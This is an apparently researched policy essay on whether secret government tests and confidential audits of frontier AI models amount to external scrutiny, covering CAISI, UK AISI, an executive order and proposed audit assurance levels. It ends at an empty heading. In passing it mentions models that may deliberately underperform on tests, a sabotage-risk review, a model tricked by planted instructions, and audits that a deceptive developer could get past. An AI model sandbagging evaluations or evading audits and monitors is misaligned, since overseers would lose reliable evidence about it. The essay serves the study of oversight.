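# Whether non-public or classified evaluations can count as external scrutiny of frontier AI models

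## What external scrutiny is for, and which parts of an evaluation can be secret

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system with abilities close to the best available at the time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models no more than one year behind the best performers on a broad set of tests. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen, so companies and governments test the models, usually before release and sometimes after it. Much of this testing is not public, and some of it is secret by law or by contract. AI policy specialists disagree about whether a test that outsiders cannot inspect can still serve as an outside check.

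### How an evaluation works and who runs it

An evaluation measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes four techniques. In the one that needs the fewest resources, the model answers a fixed set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In an agent test, the model gets tools and a goal, such as finding a string of text hidden on a target computer. Red-teamers, specialists in fields such as biology or computer intrusion, probe the model by hand to see whether it will give dangerous help. Uplift studies compare people who work with the model to people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute plans to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and move to slower methods,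 which can take several weeks, when a result looks worrying.

A score means little unless the evaluator also has a baseline (the score of human experts or other models on the same test) and a threshold (the level at which somebody has to act).

Developers run most of these tests on their own models, which they know best but also want to sell. Private evaluators run others, and developers pay some of them. METR, an American research group, takes no fee. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It has also tested some models, including DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement.

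Government testers include UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

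All of these outsiders depend on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluators as typically short of model access, technical information and time.

### Four jobs

The term "external scrutiny" comes from *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), where it means involving people who do not work for the developer. This test is loose, because a developer can control assessors it does not employ. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto unfavourable findings. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this problem, and wanted developers to give up some control over who does the scrutinising, how much they are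 paid, what they examine, what access they get and what happens to the results. It is therefore more useful to define external scrutiny as examination of a developer's safety claims that is done by people the developer does not control and that can lead to correction or consequences.

People want four things from external scrutiny. One is to find errors that the developer missed. A model can behave in far more ways than any one team can try, and outsiders bring different expertise and suspect different problems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. This can all happen in private, between an evaluator and a developer who wants to find the errors.

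Checking that the developer reports truthfully is harder, because the developer may not want to know the truth, or may not want others to know it. Anderljung and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests. The examiner needs evidence the developer did not select, and must be free to contradict the developer.

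Scrutiny also informs members of the public who have decisions to make, such as users, customers, insurers, legislators and campaigners. Car safety is the familiar model. US government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data and share it with anyone interested.

The last job of external scrutiny is to make someone answerable. A finding should oblige a named person or body to fix the fault, explain the decision or bear a penalty. Good testing does not create that obligation by itself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but observes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Scrutineers should be answerable too. Enron's external auditors missed or failed to report a continuing fraud.

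### What an evaluator can withhold

Arguments about secret testing often treat an evaluation as one thing, either open or closed. It has at least eight parts, and someone can withhold each of them separately:

- The test questions. If they were public, developers could train a model on the answers, and in biology or computer security a good list of questions may itself point to the steps that matter.
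- The method: prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring rules. UK AISI wants developers to be able to trust its results without seeing its full methodology.
- The pass threshold. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, leaves the capability level for "covered" models to a classified process.
- The raw results, such as transcripts, individual scores and failed runs.
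- The conclusions. In June 2026, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.
- The evaluator's identity. A developer can credit "outside experts" and name none.
- The terms of access: which version of the model, for how long, who paid, who could block publication. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.
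- The fact that a test took place. Under the White House's testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to say who took part.

Evaluation reports often omit routine details about how the evaluation was arranged. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed various matters, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", meaning how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. Developers wrote many of the reports about their own models, where there is hardly any question of choosing an evaluator, but all seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI scored zero on integrity as well. Such gaps can arise without the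 involvement of an intelligence agency. Practice has improved somewhat since then. METR's 2026 reports, for example, state the terms on which it worked.

### An invented test of help with bioweapons

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model could help a person with no laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. It writes 200 questions about the practical steps at which amateurs fail. Virologists average 60 per cent on the test. Before testing the model, the institute decides that any model scoring 60 per cent or more may go on sale only with extra safeguards. The model scores 57 per cent, and the verdict is "below the threshold".

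If the institute publishes everything except the questions, it can still find errors and report them to the developer, and it can still contradict a developer who claims that the model knows no virology. Readers learn the score, the experts' score, the threshold and the verdict. If the next model scores 65 per cent and goes on sale without extra safeguards, they can ask who allowed it. They can also criticise the verdict without seeing the questions. On 200 questions, a score of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a different set of questions of the same kind could easily have put the model over the threshold.

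Keeping the questions and answer key secret prevents outside virologists from spotting a wrong answer, or noticing if the questions test textbook knowledge when the hard part is handling cells. A second group of experts with access could check for these problems, and a public description of the topics would help a little.

Keeping the threshold secret instead weakens every purpose of external scrutiny except finding errors, which is largely unaffected. If the published result is "57 per cent, below the level of concern", readers cannot tell whether the score was three points below the threshold or thirty. They therefore cannot dispute a developer's claim of a comfortable margin. They also cannot tell whether the institute first set the threshold at 55 per cent and raised it after seeing the score.

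Hiding both the score and the verdict is even worse. The developer can then truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model before release, without customers learning how the model did. If the model had scored 75 per cent and gone on sale unchanged, only officials would know that someone had ignored a warning. They might act on it, but the public could not judge whether they had.

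How much secrecy weakens external scrutiny depends heavily on which part of the evaluation is secret. A nearly complete secret evaluation can still help find errors, provided the developer hears the result and wants to fix the fault. Informing the public and holding people to account require a public threshold and verdict. US export controls have long used a similar division. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the government published key lengths for encryption and performance limits for hardware but kept its assessment methods classified. However, developers can design a product to sit just under a published threshold, and publishing a verdict may be dangerous if it shows thieves which model is worth stealing.

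### Classified, confidential and merely unpublished

In a classified evaluation, the methods, thresholds or results are secret by law and open only to people with a government clearance. In a confidential evaluation, evidence is withheld because of a contract or a commercial choice. For example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Other material is merely unpublished. Its holder has not released it, but no law or contract forbids release. The CAISI reports may be at least partly in this last category, since an instruction to stop publishing does not by itself make a report classified.

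The kind of secrecy determines who can end it. Only the government can declassify material. A developer and an evaluator can rewrite their contract, and some have done so. For example, four companies gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without getting a right to approve the report, though each could still hold back its own information. If material is merely unpublished, whoever has it can decide to publish it. One test can involve more than one kind of secrecy, as when a government runs classified benchmarks on a model that it holds under a non-disclosure agreement. Any of these holders can also redact a document, removing passages before publication, instead of withholding all of it.

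### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Outsiders can scrutinize a model without running it, by reviewing the long documents in which developers now argue that a model is safe enough. METR did this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the report with and without its redactions, questioned staff, and graded each main claim on its evidence and reasoning. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Brundage and colleagues would call checking a particular claim "verification" and measuring a property "evaluation". They use "audit" for a systematic process that can include both and that covers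 a company's practices as well as its models.

Secrecy affects testing and review differently. If a tester keeps its questions secret, another tester can write new ones and try them on the same model once it is on sale, although probably not on a version without safeguards. Others can also easily check a reviewer's objections to a developer's reasoning. For instance, METR complained that Anthropic had treated the ease of tricking Opus 4 with planted instructions as evidence that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, and any reader of the public report could have made the same complaint. But METR's agreement that the argument extended to Opus 4.1 rested on redacted information about how the models differed. Outsiders can't recreate that sort of evidence by experiment, so readers have to trust the reviewer, who often has to trust the developer.

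Neither arrangement requires anyone to argue against the conclusion. An independent advocate would have access to the secret evidence and argue against the conclusion on behalf of those who cannot see it. Some courts already use security-cleared lawyers, known as special advocates, in this role.

The most demanding standard is full external review, in which an independent reviewer sees the relevant evidence, can challenge it, and can publish conclusions that others can check. Views differ on how close a secret test can come to this standard. Some hold that classified government testing counts as external scrutiny, because government testers are independent of the company and can use intelligence that no private auditor has. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, hold that a confidential audit counts if the auditor is independent, sees the evidence and can publish its own judgement. A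 third group holds that testing doesn't count if no outsider can examine it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes a similar position, calling for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

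## The case for counting classified government testing

The definition of external scrutiny does not require publication. If government testers discover that a model can break into a power company's network, and the developer strengthens the safeguards before release, the testers have scrutinised the developer even if nobody else hears about it. Supporters of classified testing can also argue that, for some dangers, any test that isn't secret would be much worse.

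### Tests that would help an attacker

Computer security offers the clearest examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model tries to break into 22 isolated targets, built around flaws in the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. OpenAI therefore published the scores but not the names of the software.

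In another exercise, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and left it to find an attack on its own. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version without some of the normal protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. OpenAI withheld the browser's name and the details of the attack because some systems might still be vulnerable. Publishing either test in full would have shown criminals how to break into software that people were using. This kind of secrecy can be temporary, since the danger falls once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes.

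Secrecy also keeps a test accurate. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, measures whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspects that its training data included information about some old flaws. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). That test will also become less accurate as later models train on newer data. An intelligence agency with its own stock of undisclosed flaws would find it easier to keep testing models on flaws absent from their training data.

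These examples don't show that the tester has to be a government. Irregular, a private security company, also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successful attacks used zero-days. A private company can keep such flaws secret while the makers fix them. The scores became public in every case, so the examples support keeping test material secret temporarily, but not withholding the results.

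Government knowledge matters more when the secret information is about attackers. UK AISI wants to base its tests on "risk modelling", which means working out how a particular kind of attacker could use a model to do harm, step by step. This often requires very sensitive information about both the steps and the potential attackers. To test the risk from inexperienced attackers, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users. Developers have to rely partly on imagination. OpenAI, for example, wrote three detailed biological and chemical scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and showed them only to selected outsiders. A state evaluator may know what real groups have tried and where they got stuck.

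### Nuclear weapons, where no public test could exist

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a government tester. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A university could ask a model how to build a bomb, but could not lawfully circulate an accurate answer key. Grading is sensitive too, because an official who publicly marks a model's answer as correct confirms a design detail.

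The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, already has people who know sensitive nuclear information and are cleared to discuss it. Anthropic has said that NNSA specialists have been testing its Claude models since 2024 for whether they reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The two organisations later built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about reactors or medicine. The NNSA supplied warning signs at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers use them.

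This arrangement counts as external scrutiny because Anthropic does not control the NNSA and the testing led to a new safeguard, a classifier. Anthropic's engineers could act on the specialists' knowledge without seeing all of it. Outsiders can test how the classifier handles harmless questions, but they can't tell whether it catches dangerous ones, because they don't know which details are dangerous. They have to rely on the NNSA's judgment for that, and no public body could replace the NNSA.

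### Independence and access

A government tester doesn't earn more when a model launches on time, and it doesn't need the developer to hire it again. UK AISI argues that outside evaluators get much of their legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. If an evaluator had such a conflict, the developer could steer it towards tests that the model is likely to pass.

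Government testers can also test versions of a model that the public cannot use. The most useful is a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If an ordinary model scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused to answer. On one OpenAI test about mistakes in laboratory procedures, for example, Astra scored 48 per cent, but 63 per cent after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Someone who tricks the model into answering, or steals it and trains the refusals away, gets performance closer to the 63 per cent figure.

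Besides a helpful-only model, UK AISI wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, give the model extra training, and talk to the company's own testers about their findings. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log its queries, so that they stay secret.

Private evaluators sometimes get similar access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a helpful-only version of Astra before release. So the state is not alone in being free from sales pressure or having access to unguarded models. Its distinctive advantages are its secret knowledge and its power to act, including the power to take a model off the market, which no private auditor has. De Mooy recounts how, in the summer of 2026, the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days.

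### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the main civilian tester in the United States, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, its new duties included leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*.

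In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with two other developers, which it had renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. An expert on weapons or foreign hackers can therefore improve a test without moving to CAISI or making that knowledge public.

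Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". CAISI made the weaker claim that its agreements "support" such testing. It also did not say how many of its 40-plus completed evaluations were classified. Most probably were not, given its earlier remit. The total is good evidence that developers will hand over their models, including unreleased ones, but weak evidence of how well classified testing works.

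CAISI has shown that a government tester can publish its findings. It examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that they lagged behind in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. However, a US agency has less reason to hesitate to criticise a Chinese company's models than an American company's.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump ordered a second, more secret channel on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the heads of the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to set it up. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI,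 is only consulted.

The process has these steps:

1. **The benchmark.** Officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Help with biological weapons, and other dangers unrelated to hacking, fall outside it.
2. **The designation.** Officials set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The determination belongs to the Director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
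3. **The request.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. **The access period.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure apply.
5. **The partners.** The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

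The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, not a civilian standards body, decides which models are covered. It also warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public will not get its usual chance to comment on a federal standard. Supporters of classified testing think the NSA makes sense for this role because its staff break into well-defended computers professionally, so it is reasonable to ask them whether a model can do the same. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

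Thirty days should be enough for serious testing, since UK AISI allows one to two weeks for its standard tests. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the order. The access period comes before release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. This gives the government an early look, but the developer might change the model or its safeguards afterwards.

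The order provides for officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Officials decide what is appropriate, and a developer could not use the order to demand its own results, because another clause prevents the order from creating rights enforceable against the government. A developer that never learns what the NSA found can't fix it. The inclusion of researchers does leave room for a second group of experts to check the NSA's work, if officials allow it.

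Correction could also happen without any change to the model. Section 2 of the order sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. If a secret test shows that a model can break a common database program, the clearinghouse could get the program repaired before the model goes on sale. This is probably the best practical argument for early classified access, because warning the public first would also warn attackers.

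Section 3 does not authorise the government to require a licence, permit or clearance before anyone releases a model, so designating a model as covered gives the NSA no power to stop its release. Any consequences have to come from other laws, as with the export-control order against Anthropic, or from informal pressure. Ropes & Gray expects that pressure to grow, because once most large companies join a voluntary process, the rest can be expected to join too.

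### What developers say about it

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

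On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." He also expects close work with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improve.

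Altman was less happy about an earlier case, in June, when the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. He told employees in a memo, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI complied, and GPT-5.6 had a restricted rollout for about two weeks. The episode doesn't show that a test result led to the restriction, but it is better evidence of outside influence than Altman's praise for the Astra review, because the government got a company to do something it did not want to do.

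The wider software industry also favors federal testing. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right body to do it. His group wants frontier models evaluated at the federal level because of the national security implications.

All these statements come from the companies being tested or their representatives. They help show whether developers cooperate with testers, since developers won't give unreleased models to testers they distrust. But they are weak evidence of rigour, because a company could also find an easy review productive. In his remarks, Altman didn't say what the reviewers tested, whether they found a problem, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

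### UK AISI keeps its tests secret and publishes results

The UK institute makes a stronger case than anything in the United States because it keeps its tests secret but publishes some of its findings. Early on, it published results for four large language models and released Inspect, the software framework in which it writes its tests. Outsiders can use Inspect to build their own tests without learning the institute's questions.

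It also partly makes up for the missing details. Before it gets access to a model, it writes down the background, the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claims it expects to make, and has its research directors and outside advisers review them. This is a form of preregistration, which scientists use to stop themselves from choosing a method after seeing the results. To avoid overstating what a model can do, it also uses separate sets of tasks for finding the best prompts and for scoring.

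The institute has strict internal security, dividing its staff into groups with different access and giving a code name to each major AI company and each pre-release test. Developers therefore have some reason to trust it with unreleased models, and it can still publish afterwards.

Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Companies are unlikely to invent weaknesses in their own products and credit a government with finding them, so this is fairly good evidence that UK AISI finds real faults. It is much weaker evidence that CAISI finds none, since CAISI's discoveries may be classified or missing from the reports.

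Funding could explain much of the difference. According to Transformer, the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The institute also has close links to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. It has still published, which suggests that a government can use intelligence expertise in its tests without keeping every result secret.

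### What supporters have to concede

Even a perfect classified test could not show that a model is safe, and a company that advertises a secret government test as proof of safety is claiming more than the testers do. UK AISI considers the science too immature for evaluations to serve as certification, and admits that it is far from drawing out everything a determined attacker could get from a model. Semafor, in an opinion piece partly defending the secrecy of the US framework, also accepts that nobody expects to certify a model as truly safe.

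Semafor's defence also creates a problem for this view. It sees the real use of the US process as giving the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable for attack as well as defence and which any government would want to keep private. That is a good reason for secrecy, but gathering intelligence is different from scrutinising the developer. The NSA could learn a great deal about Astra's hacking ability and use it without ever asking whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

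A government tester that is independent of a company can still share the company's interests. Under the 2025 list of its duties, CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government and is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The order's stated policy is to promote innovation as well as security. Officials who want American companies to beat their foreign competitors may be reluctant to conclude that an American model's release should be delayed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre's officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries some critics.

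Officials can also ignore good testers. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government took it offline, and Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. If so, the testing did not cause the shutdown. Supporters need a mechanism that connects test results to government decisions, and section 3 of the order does not provide one.

The public gets very little from the present US arrangement, because the finished framework is secret and the administration has halted CAISI's publications. Supporters can concede this and still defend classified tests. De Mooy criticises the framework but agrees that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release. She would follow the example of export controls, keeping the tests classified but publishing the trigger for review. The NNSA still could not publish its answer key under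 any such compromise, but the NSA could say whether it had tested a model and whether the developer had fixed the problems it found.

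## The case for counting confidential audits with published conclusions

Under the US system of classified testing, officials can learn that a model is dangerous without telling the public. In a confidential audit, the evidence also stays secret, but the auditor publishes a verdict. Brundage and colleagues argue in detail for such audits and want every frontier AI developer to undergo them.

Brundage and colleagues start from the premise that outsiders can check little for themselves. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but that doesn't reveal how the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy), what staff do with unreleased models, or whether managers follow their own safety rules. They expect the problem to grow because companies may keep some dangerous models for internal use and say less about their safeguards, to avoid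 helping people break them. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on tests.

Publishing everything about a frontier AI model wouldn't replace a confidential audit. Some details are trade secrets, some would help attackers, and many mean little without an expert to interpret them. Companies also can't credibly vouch for themselves, because they're under pressure to release their products. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories deal with the same problem by examining private information and publishing a conclusion that others can use.

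Government testers could do some of this work, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt as fast as the technology changes. They also don't want a single institution to hold too much power over AI. They propose that private auditors examine the companies, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Some of the authors have a stake in this proposal because they work for organisations that already evaluate models and could become auditors, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

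### What an audit covers

An audit in this sense verifies the company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, which can come from regulations, industry practice or the company's own policies. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a public product doesn't qualify.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from interacting with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

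The audit should examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's risks. The public product may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. An engineer may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software links its actions into a long task. And if someone steals the weights, the safeguards on the public product no longer matter. Auditors should therefore look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware, as well as at its models. Unexplained use of computing power might point to an undisclosed training run.

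### Conditions for trusting the verdict

To be independent, lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. An audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on one client or mix auditing with consulting. People who move between developers and auditors should wait out a cooling-off period. The fee must not depend on the result, and auditors should choose their own methods and be able to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

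Auditors' access should match the risk and the confidence readers want. It can include unreleased models, records of decisions, incident reports and interviews with staff. Companies can protect their secrets by having auditors work on site, giving them monitored laptops, or showing the most sensitive files to only part of the team. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

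The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. The company could publish this summary itself, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions.

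A confidential audit with published conclusions comes close to full external review, but readers of the public summary can't check its reasoning against the evidence. Brundage and colleagues say only that another auditor, with the unredacted report and the same access, should be able to repeat the main steps. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on someone appointing that second auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

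Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show what readers must assume to trust an audit. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What a reader must still assume | When feasible, and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, queried from outside, with some safeguards switched on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | The company's statements are true, and findings about one system don't hide problems elsewhere | Now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
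| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal workings of important systems; samples of training data and logs; safety documents; decision records; staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with large investment; several million dollars a year |
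| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections, with several independently chosen teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with large investment; several million dollars a year |

A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

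The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The audits that companies could buy in 2026 would therefore help find errors and inform the public, but would offer little protection against a developer that lied skilfully.

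AAL-4 would probably also require governments to take part, since its auditors might need security clearances and national security information. At that level, private audits and classified tests begin to merge.

### One claim at a low and a high level

Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards block help with bioweapons. An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks on the claim. It would turn off the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and use its own private questions to test what dangerous information the model can provide. It would then turn the classifiers back on and have specialists try to get the same information. It would also read an overview of the safeguards and interview a few key staff. It might publish the conclusion that it found no reliable way past the safeguards in three weeks.

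That finding is useful, particularly if the auditor also reports that the model gave knowledgeable answers without its filters. But readers must assume that customers get the filter settings the auditor tested, that the company hasn't given a favoured customer weaker filters, and that a patient attacker with three months would do no better than the auditor did.

At AAL-3, the auditor would stay for years and could examine every version of the model, including those for internal use or particular customers. If an engineer loosened a filter, automatic monitoring would flag the change, and the favourable finding would lapse until someone had reviewed it. The auditor would also check the security of the weights and look at exceptions to the safety rules as managers granted them. It could then conclude that the safeguards had been in force all year on every version that outsiders could use.

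The AAL-3 auditor still couldn't rule out a new way of getting past the filters. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a high-assurance audit can miss weaknesses that the whole industry has overlooked. The deeper audit includes more testing, but much of the extra cost goes toward checking whether the company is telling the truth and applying its safeguards consistently. It is therefore more useful to a reader who distrusts the developer than to one who worries about an unusually inventive attacker.

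### Accountants, aircraft inspectors and AI auditors

A financial auditor's opinion is credible partly because the auditor can face consequences for a bad one. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron and other scandals, sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can discipline them. Investors can sometimes sue an auditor as well. Aviation has stronger controls, because authorities must approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. The industry must also report incidents, and some failures can lead to criminal charges.

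AI auditing has made the most progress on shared standards. One standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods. But there are no generally accepted criteria for how safe a frontier model has to be, so two auditors could study the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule. Existing regulations mostly require companies to have a safety policy and place few demands on its content. An auditor who checks a company against its own policy is therefore using criteria the company partly wrote.

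Licensing was still only a proposal in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. They also say accredited organisations should carry out AAL-2 audits, the level they recommended for the most advanced companies, so their recommendation depended on a programme that didn't yet exist.

AI auditors also lacked a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could repeat audits to test their quality and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Government would approve its standards. To prevent capture by one government or the industry, several governments could appoint its board members, many of them from outside AI and auditing.

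Society wants careless auditors to pay for their mistakes, but AI auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. An auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an audit would be most valuable, for fear that the developer would sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

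Even an industry with all these institutions can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Brundage and colleagues treat the case as a warning about self-certification and excessive deference, which let commercial pressure override safety. They conclude that auditors must do rigorous technical work and not rely on the company's assurances. An AAL-1 audit falls short of that standard because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call such limited work an audit.

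The word "audit" can mislead, as it does in finance, where the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. The AALs could reduce this confusion, but probably only if companies advertise "limited assurance" as prominently as "audited".

### When the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

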